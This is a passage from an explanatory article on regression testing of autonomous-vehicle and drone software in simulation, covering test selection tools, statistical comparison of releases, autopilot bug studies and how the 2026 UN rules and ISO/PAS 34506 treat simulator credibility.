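2. Rerun it on the faulty software, several times if the verdict varies. If it never fails, the stored test hasn't captured the fault.
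3. Fix the fault and check that the test now passes.
4. Rerun the whole suite. Faster braking might, for instance, make the car brake hard for vehicles that only drift towards the lane line.
5. Compare the results with those of the last release and decide whether to ship.

The scenario then stays in the suite. Engineers also reconstruct failures from real drives and flights in simulation and add them to the suite. PX4's *Testing and QA notes from DevSummit workshop* lists the idea of trying to crash a drone by remote control, then turning the flight data into a simulated test.

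### Why retraining is harder to check

In hand-written software, engineers can often trace which functions use a changed line and rerun the tests that reach them. This doesn't work for a neural network that drives a car, because retraining adjusts weights that nearly every decision depends on. Adding thousands of traffic cone images to the training data may also change how the car responds to cyclists.

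*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, a tool that searches directly for side effects of software changes. It runs the old and new versions on the same scenarios. Exactly how a car should drive is often unclear, so the tool checks whether the car's behaviour changes as expected between two related runs. For example, the car should slow down when fog reduces visibility.

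Suppose that when the tester adds fog, the old version slows from 50 to 40 km/h and the new one speeds up to 55 km/h. Only the new version breaks the rule, by at least 5 km/h. CoCoMagic looks for scenarios where this difference between versions is large, while staying close to situations from earlier runs. In tests of the driving system Interfuser in CARLA, it found a larger number of distinct, severe differences than the simpler baseline searches.

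The method can miss faults that both versions share, though. If both speed up equally in fog, the difference is zero, so the search does not report the problem.

### Choosing which tests to run

At 13 minutes a run, a suite of 10,000 scenarios would occupy 100 computers for about 22 hours. Teams have three ways to get useful results sooner:

- **Test selection** picks the tests that matter for a particular change and skips the rest.
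- **Test prioritisation** keeps all the tests but runs those most likely to fail first. If 10 of 1,000 tests fail and the order is random, the first failure turns up after about 91 tests on average.
- **Suite reduction** removes redundant tests from the suite.

Most of a recorded motorway drive is straight driving at constant speed, so the review *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) suggests reducing the test by replaying only the distinctive parts, such as another car cutting in. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) automates this. It cuts recordings into segments, reduces them and ranks what remains by the variety of driving scenes it covers.

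### SDC-Scissor

SDC-Scissor selects tests by predicting which ones will fail. In its simple tests, a car has to stay in its lane on a flat road through green fields on a sunny day.

1. A program generates roads.
2. SDC-Scissor computes features of each road without simulating anything, such as its length, the number of left and right turns, the total turning angle and the tightest bend.
3. It runs some of the roads in the BeamNG simulator and records whether the car left its lane.
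4. It trains a classifier on the features and verdicts.
5. It applies the classifier to new roads and simulates only those that it expects to fail.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, which presents the tool, reports an accuracy of about 70% for the best classifier. About 65% of the tests this classifier predicted would fail did fail, and it identified about 80% of all failing tests. These figures exclude the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky.

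The savings were largest when failures were rare. In a pool where 5% of tests failed, finding ten failures took 171 runs with random selection and 98.5 with SDC-Scissor. In a pool where 70% failed, random selection took 14 runs and SDC-Scissor took 11. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* also compared the tool with choosing the tests with the longest roads. On a newer dataset, 80% of the tests chosen by the best classifiers failed, versus 60% of those with the longest roads and 43% of those chosen at random.

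The simulation time needed for training can cancel out the time saved. In the 5% pool, SDC-Scissor saved 57 minutes of simulation per search, but its 4,068 training tests would have taken about 50 hours to run at the same speed. It would therefore need more than 50 such searches to break even. In six hours, a version that started with only 60 tests and kept learning found 256 failures, compared with 265 for the pre-trained version and 195 for random testing.

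The tool was much less useful for a cautious driving program that failed only 19% of its tests. The program failed 23% of the tests that the classifier flagged, so the classifier was barely better than chance. This is discouraging for using the tool on mature driving software, which should fail rarely.

More fundamentally, the study never compared successive releases, because neither driving program had an earlier version. It showed that a classifier can recognise difficult roads, but a regression is a failure in a test that used to pass. A classifier trained on the old release's results will tend to label such a test safe and skip it. Classifiers trained on one driving program also made worse predictions for the other.

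Testers can also run a random sample of the skipped tests as a safeguard, which takes little compute. If an update breaks 1% of the skipped tests, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

### The test-selection competition

In 2025, the software testing conference ICST held its first competition for such tools. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five entrants with random selection on 36 test suites. Each tool could learn from 80% of a suite and then chose tests from the remaining 20%.

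| Tool | Tests selected per suite | Share that failed | Simulation time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 s |
| DRVN Tool | 14 | 74% | 73 s |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 s |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 s |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 s |
| Random | 88 | 38% | 156 s |

The share of selected tests that failed doesn't show how many failures a tool missed. An average suite had about 181 tests, of which about 70 failed. ITS4SDC caught roughly 55 of those failures. DRVN Tool scores almost as well in the table but caught only about 10, because it selected so few tests.

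All the tests within a suite came from the same driving software with the same settings, so the competition doesn't show whether the tools could find regressions either.

Adding information about how the car drove may help. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Ali grouped road sections by their shape and the car's behaviour on them in earlier runs, then kept and ranked representative tests. This cut the resources needed to run the tests by up to 89% while keeping most of the failing tests. The ranking carried over only partly from one lane-keeping network to another, so it is likely to become less accurate when a team retrains its network, although two releases of one network probably have more in common than two different networks.

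### Comparing two releases

Suppose the old release fails 1% of runs and the new one 2%. To detect this difference with separate random runs, a team needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

runs per release, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the releases are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. At 43 cents and 13 minutes a run, the comparison costs about $2,000 and takes 1,000 computer-hours. With only 1,000 runs per release, the team would miss the doubling more than half the time.

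Running both releases on the same scenarios with the same seeds can reduce the number. In this invented example, each release drives the same 1,000 scenarios:

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old release passes** | 977 | 13 |
| **Old release fails** | 3 | 7 |

The old release failed 10 of the 1,000 scenarios and the new one failed 20. McNemar's test uses only the 16 scenarios where the verdicts differ. The new release alone failed 13 of these, and the old release alone failed 3. If the releases were equally good, each of the 16 failures would be equally likely to come from either release, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of only 2%. Treating the results as two separate samples gives about 7%, which most teams would not count as a significant difference.

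The number of pairs needed is roughly 7.84 × D/(p₁ − p₂)², where D is the share of scenarios on which the verdicts differ. With D at 1.6%, as in the table, the team needs about 1,250 pairs. If the new release fails everywhere the old one did, D falls to 1% and about 780 pairs are enough. If the two sets of failures overlap only by chance, the team still needs about 2,300 pairs.

Flaky tests increase the number of scenarios whose verdicts differ between releases. If 100 scenarios each fail in one run out of five regardless of the release, comparing two identical releases would produce about 16 apparent regressions and 16 apparent fixes. A team can measure this effect by running the old release twice and counting the verdicts that change.

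A software release can reduce the total number of failed scenarios and still introduce a serious regression. If a release fixes 30 failures at motorway junctions but makes the vehicle hit pedestrians in 10 scenarios that previously passed, it has 20 fewer failures overall but should not ship. Engineers therefore need to look at each new failure individually.

The developers of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot also judge a new release against the previous one. In April 2026, they were reviewing a fault that made copters climb 2 m before landing in one of the return-home modes. According to ArduPilot's meeting notes, the fault did not block version 4.7 because version 4.6 had it too. This rule stops a release from introducing new problems, but a team that relied on it alone could keep an old fault indefinitely.

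### Simulation in drone development

ArduPilot and PX4 both use continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds and tests changes to the code. Every change proposed to ArduPilot triggers simulated tests for each type of vehicle, including copters, planes, submarines and blimps. The server also tests small pieces of code separately and builds the software for flight-controller boards. An older ArduPilot post gives a total of around 300 tests, plus builds for 19 boards.

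The simulated tests use ArduPilot's own simple simulator. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) describes how these tests worked at the time. A script placed the vehicle at a fixed position, sent it one command after another and checked that it completed each one. The vehicle then carried out a preprogrammed mission by itself. The simulated clock ran at ten times real speed.

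Even quick tests take a long time when there are many of them. ArduPilot's *Modify autotest to notify Discord when run is complete* (2020), a feature request, says the project had to run fewer tests on each change so they would finish sooner, but wanted more tests overall. It adds that people often ignored the larger suite's results. Developers are even more likely to ignore results when tests are unreliable, because they learn to dismiss failures. In June 2026, an ArduPilot developer submitted fixes for a test suite whose results had been unstable for years.

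Less public detail is available about PX4. The undated workshop notes say that developers were afraid to add features because so little of the code had tests. The notes propose using continuous integration to stop code coverage from falling.

### Which autopilot bugs simulation can reproduce

Simple simulations can reproduce most of the autopilot bugs that developers have fixed. Timperley and colleagues examined 228 bug fixes in ArduPilot's history and worked out what it would take to trigger each bug:

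| Needed to trigger or observe the bug | Bugs (of 228) |
|---|---|
| A particular configuration | 81 |
| Environmental conditions, such as wind or obstacles | 22 |
| Several events at once | 13 |
| Physical hardware | 10 |

In one case, a copter that received two commands to arm its motors could not be armed again after disarming. In another, a parachute command sent while the vehicle was on the ground started a motor. Testing for these bugs requires someone to think of the sequence of commands, but it doesn't require realistic wind or images. Only about six of the bugs would crash the program, while 205 made the vehicle behave wrongly, so a test has to specify what the vehicle should do.

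The figures probably overstate how well simulation finds bugs. Timperley and colleagues judged many bugs by reading the code and the description of the fix, without running the faulty version. They also note that simple bugs may be over-represented because they are easier for users to report and for developers to fix.

Sensor failures are harder to cover. Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, studied 215 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4. Mishandled sensor failures accounted for 20% of the bugs but 40% of those that made a drone crash. Of the 44 sensor bugs, 47% were reproducible with default settings if the tester made a sensor fail.

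The timing of a sensor failure can also determine whether a drone crashes. In one ArduPilot bug, the motion sensors failed during the last 2 m of a landing. The software tried to fly home using GPS, which is too imprecise for climbing so close to the ground, and the drone crashed. The same response would have been safe at normal altitude. With seven sensors and 1,000 readings a second, there are more than 100,000 combinations of which sensors fail and when to choose from for each second of flight.

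Avis, a tool that Taylor and colleagues built, makes simulated sensors fail around the time a drone changes mode, for example from cruising to landing. It caught all five known bugs that the researchers put back into the code, while an existing method caught none. It also found 10 new bugs, two of which developers had confirmed by the time of publication. Avis simulates only sensors that stop working and report the failure, so it would miss bugs that depend on plausible but wrong readings.

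*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* used simulation to show that the bug histories in both autopilots' repositories understate how often sensor bugs occur and how serious they are. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) found new logic flaws in how the two autopilots handle mission commands and confirmed them by running the software.

All these studies concern flight-control software, which mostly works with positions, speeds and commands. They provide little evidence about drones that use cameras to avoid obstacles. In tests of those drones, a simple simulator could hide detection errors, as one did in the small-car study.

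### Tuning to the suite

Developers who see the same scenarios every day may end up with software that handles those scenarios and little else, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate versions on 1,000 scenarios, and each version has a true failure rate of 2%. If their failures are independent, the version with the fewest failures will have about 12 instead of the expected 20, purely by luck.

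The usual remedy for tuning software to known scenarios is a held-out suite, which developers don't see and the team uses only to decide on releases. Each failure that engineers investigate becomes a known scenario, so the team has to keep adding new ones. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. The organisers of the ICST competition did not share their benchmark with entrants, but they built it from SensoDat, a dataset that was already public.

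Another remedy is to vary the stored scenarios. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure of the driving system Autoware in the CARLA simulator. A language model describes the likely cause and proposes variants, for example with different weather or another car in a different place. Fixed rules then turn each proposal into a scenario the simulator can run.

Researchers used language models to produce 360 variants of 30 failures, then checked 180 by hand for the original cause. It was clearly present in 65, partly present in 34 and absent from 81. For failures that involved a collision, only 11% of the variants clearly kept the cause. When the models received only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure, 53 of 180 variants kept it. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 10% of the time (McNemar's test), so the benefit of describing the cause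 to the models is uncertain. Newer language models may do better.

When a team tests a fix, a variant may pass because the fix worked or because the variant never contained the fault. The team should first run each variant on the old software and keep only those that fail for the original reason. Cao and colleagues found that counting violations is not enough, since 94 of the 180 variants produced a violation but only 65 clearly had the right cause.

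### Stale scenarios and simulator updates

Old scenarios can stop testing what they were meant to test. For example, if a new release drives slightly faster, the other car may no longer cut in ahead of it. The test should therefore check that the intended event happened, and count the run as invalid if it didn't.

Simulators change too. BeamNG was not compatible with earlier versions, so SDC-Scissor's developers had to generate a new dataset for one of their comparisons. Birchler and colleagues list Udacity, SVL and DeepDrive among the simulators whose development had stopped or slowed.

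Teams can store the exact simulator version with each test, but they will eventually want the improvements in a newer version. They should then run the old software release in the new simulator before comparing releases. Suppose the old release fails 12 tests in the old simulator and 30 in the new one, and the new release fails 25 in the new one. The software has improved, although comparing 12 with 25 would suggest a regression. The old release's extra failures mean the simulator has become more demanding or less accurate.

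### Failures that nobody has stored

Passing a regression suite shows only that the software does not repeat known failures in the scenarios the team saved. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again within months of an update meant to prevent it. Testing on regenerated variants of the saved scenarios protects against somewhat more failures, but the variants stay close to failures that have already happened.

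A team can reduce this weakness by also running a new search on every release and adding whatever it finds to the stored tests. A search like CoCoMagic's suits this especially well because it looks for what the update changed. The stored tests are still worth running because a fault that has already caused one failure is an obvious thing to check for before shipping.

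## When regulators accept simulated evidence

Developers know from experience how far to trust the simulator they test with. The authority that approves the vehicle didn't build that simulator and may never have seen it run, so the simulation needs credibility, meaning documented grounds for relying on it for a stated purpose.

### Credibility and fidelity

A simulator can have high fidelity without being credible. Suppose a simulator reproduced braking distances on a wet road to within 10 cm, but the team kept no record of the comparison with real braking and has since changed the tyre model. An outsider would have no reason to rely on the simulator, even if its results were still accurate.

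A crude simulator can be credible for a narrow use. In the small-car study described earlier, a simple simulator hid the software's detection errors but closely reproduced the planner's paths when the planner received the true positions of the obstacles. An assessor with that documented comparison could reasonably accept the simulator for planner tests on similar courses, but not for lidar tests.

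Verification checks that the simulator calculates correctly. In the earlier example of a car braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s², the exact stopping distance is 33.3 m, but a game engine with steps of 0.1 seconds calculated 34.3 m. Engineers can find this error without a real car by halving the step and seeing the answer change. Validation compares the simulator with the real world. If the real brakes only achieve 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop, so a simulator that gives 33.3 m is wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. The scope of use is the range of conditions for which the validation holds, such as dry roads at up to 80 km/h.

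The 2022 EU regulation that contains the cut-in formula also covers the credibility of the whole simulation toolchain, meaning the programs and models that together produce a simulated result. Assessors consider what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its algorithms are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the system under test. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), which compares five frameworks for judging simulations, calls the EU's rules a useful baseline but "general and qualitative".

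### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, with matching technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

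Both require a safety case and an audited safety management system, the company's procedure for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also show that their test environments are credible, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform after launch.

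GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's delegate told the forum the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. An assessor can calculate whether a crash counts as a failure under the EU's cut-in rule, but the new rules require the assessor to judge an argument, and much of the evidence for it may be simulated.

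An amendment from two weeks before the vote requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also requires manufacturers to record their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical error estimates, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results.

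The draft called for quality in proportion to the risk, without setting a required level of fidelity. London, who works for rFpro, a seller of detailed simulations, concludes that high-stakes decisions need the most accurate simulation available. That doesn't quite follow, because a crude simulator with known errors can be better evidence than a detailed one whose errors nobody has measured.

### When the rules take effect

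As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in roughly one month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave the date as late July 2026, which is when the objection period began.

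The GTR went onto a global register on the day of the vote. Twelve members, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country brings it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start that process for some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't adopt the text. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

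### ISO/PAS 34506

Neither set of UN rules gives a detailed method for judging a simulator. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published one, ISO/PAS 34506. "PAS" means that the specification is provisional, and ISO must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it within six years. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the specification can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

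The document qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: how it performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. Testers can misuse even an accurate, carefully built simulator, for example by testing rain in one that engineers have validated only for dry roads.

ISO's summary excludes validating individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's motion. The five frameworks in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* have the opposite gap. They assess individual models but don't show how to judge a combination of them. A manufacturer therefore needs to check both the individual models and the combination.

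Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the document, hopes the document will expand to cover the latest simulation methods. Worlds generated by neural networks would be an obvious candidate.

### Braking for a pedestrian in rain

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car brakes for pedestrians in the rain. The figures are invented, but the work might go like this:

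1. State the claim and its scope. The car is driving at 40 km/h in daylight, in up to 20 mm of rain an hour, when an adult steps into its path 22 m ahead.
2. Verify the simulator. Engineers halve the time step to see whether the stopping distance changes, and check that the rain setting reduces the tyres' grip as well as altering the images.
3. Validate it. They drive the real car towards a dummy under sprinklers 20 times and repeat each run in simulation. On average, the real car needs 0.8 m more to stop, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.6 m.
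4. Turn the error into a margin. Adding two standard deviations to the average gives 2.0 m, so a simulated pass counts only if the car stops at least that far from the pedestrian.
5. Simulate the variations, and report every failure and every unexplained discrepancy.

In simulation, the car starts braking after 0.5 seconds, slows at 4.9 m/s² and stops after 18.2 m. The pedestrian stepped out 22 m ahead, so the car stops 3.8 m short, which is enough margin for the pass to count as evidence. If the pedestrian had stepped out 20 m ahead, the car would have stopped 1.8 m short. The manufacturer could not use that result as evidence, even though the car would have hit nobody.

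The 20 track runs are weak evidence about detection. If the car noticed the dummy every time, its true rate of missed pedestrians could still be as high as 14%. Ten thousand simulated runs would not lower that limit unless the simulated rain hides pedestrians as real rain does. The manufacturer could instead run the software on recordings of real pedestrians in the rain. With 300 representative encounters and no misses, the limit would fall to 1%.

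Small errors in different models can also add up. Suppose the engineers accept any model that changes the stopping distance by no more than 1.2 m. The simulated camera detects the pedestrian a tenth of a second too early, which shortens the stopping distance by 1.1 m, and the simulated brakes are 5% too strong, which shortens it by another 0.6 m. Both models pass, but together they make the simulated car stop 1.7 m too soon. The engineers would find this error only by comparing the whole simulated car with the real one.

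The manufacturer may also want to claim more than it has tested. In their survey of the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that UN guidelines recommend justifying any extrapolation beyond the validated scenarios. Extending the braking result from 40 to 45 km/h is easy to justify because the physics is well understood. Extending the detection result from daylight to dusk is harder to justify, so the manufacturer would have to run new tests or leave dusk out of the scope. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that a smaller reality gap is useful to an assessor only if someone has shown how it relates to the claim.

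### What aviation authorities accept

European and US aviation authorities accept simulation too, but for narrower purposes. In Europe, operators need an authorisation for higher-risk drone flights, such as long flights over a town. They usually apply using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which requires stronger proof as the risk rises. At the lowest level of assurance, the operator only declares that a safeguard is good enough. At the middle level, the operator supplies evidence, and at the highest, a competent third party has to accept it.

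SORA can allow an operator to use simulation instead of flight tests to prove that its emergency procedures work. At the middle level, the operator of the drone that lost GPS beside a railway could show that the landing procedure works through dedicated flight tests, or through a simulation it has shown to be valid for that purpose. At the highest level, the third party also has to validate the simulations. SORA is more permissive here than the road rules, which require virtual, track and real-world tests together. It also states its requirement that the simulation be valid in a few words, without the road rules' long list of assumptions, limits and error estimates.

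Simulation is almost unavoidable for testing collision avoidance, because nobody could safely stage enough real near-collisions to measure the risk ratio described earlier. SORA limits this ratio to 0.33 in airspace with a medium risk of meeting other aircraft and to 0.1 where the risk is high. The system in the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.15, would meet the first limit but not the second.

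In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied more on real flights to certify drones. It certified Matternet's M2 delivery drone in 2022 under "durability and reliability" criteria, which required test flights without a crash, loss of control or departure from the planned area, as well as tests of likely failures. Simulation could help a developer prepare for those flights but could not replace them. For ACAS X, however, the FAA's developers used millions of simulated encounters.

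Little public information exists on how often drone operators submit simulated evidence or how often authorities reject it. Highways News reports that the principles of ISO/PAS 34506 could also apply to aviation, but this is a design aim and does not show that aviation authorities have adopted the specification.

Aviation authorities have long evaluated the simulators that airlines use for pilot training against data from the real aircraft, and they re-evaluate them regularly. An experienced pilot can train for a new type of airliner in the best of these simulators before flying the real one. This shows that authorities can inspect simulators themselves, although the job is easier for a training simulator because it copies one well-measured aircraft that seldom changes. A simulator for driving software has to represent whole cities, and its developers may update it every week.

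### Who should check the simulator

Developers want simulation to provide much of the safety evidence because they can't wait for enough rare events to happen on real roads. Quirke puts simulation "at the core of any credible safety case". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the US, supported the GTR and its mix of test methods. But in comments on the draft, it called the credibility requirements "extremely prescriptive" because they extended to the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the requirements gave no benchmark for sufficient validation. It wants assessors to focus on how reliable a simulator's outputs are.

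The complaint about the benchmark is fair, because the rules don't settle whether the manufacturer in the rain example needs 20 track runs or 200. But comparing outputs alone would not be enough for an assessor, because the 20 comparisons check only 20 of the simulated runs. For the thousands of others, the assessor has to rely on how carefully people built and used the simulator.

Critics worry more about who checks the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned in its comments that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where no authority approves a car before sale. In the organisation's December 2024 survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported, and another 20% somewhat supported, a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as human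 drivers do.

Self-assessment can mislead even when manufacturers falsify nothing. A team that runs 40 comparisons between its simulator and a real car can find reasons to exclude the worst 20, such as a wet sensor or a badly placed dummy. The remaining 20 make the simulator look more accurate than it is.

The UN rules allow authorities to run their own confirmatory tests. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation that would let them run these tests virtually, within the scope of the toolchain, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Tests run in the manufacturer's simulator can expose a fault in the driving software but not an error in the simulator.

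The authority could check the simulator more rigorously by picking the scenarios itself, having the manufacturer submit its simulated results, and then running the same scenarios on a track. If the simulator gives the wrong pass/fail result in one scenario out of five, 14 randomly chosen scenarios would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one error. At ten minutes a run, the track tests would take less than half a day.

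Authorities also need people who can judge the results. The Alliance argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft GTR envisages, and cites this as a reason not to review them before launch. Such a lack of capacity would also be a reason to be cautious about approvals that rest on complex simulations.

Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise each other's approvals, so a poor assessment in one country could allow a vehicle onto the roads of many others. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on authorities' expertise would also apply to countries that recognise an approval, the UK's delegate answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it.

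Better guidance could make assessments more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes draft guidance that covers simulation credibility and gives examples, but the guidance was unfinished in mid-2026. The working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its agenda includes the guidance and the safety-case provisions.

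Monitoring after launch gives authorities a check that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's choice of tests. If a safety case predicts one emergency stop per 10,000 km in rain and the fleet records five, the authority can ask what the simulation got wrong. This comparison works only if manufacturers report distance driven as well as events, which Consumer Reports wants US regulators to require. An authority can also act directly on the road record, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did on 11 November 2026 when it barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways.
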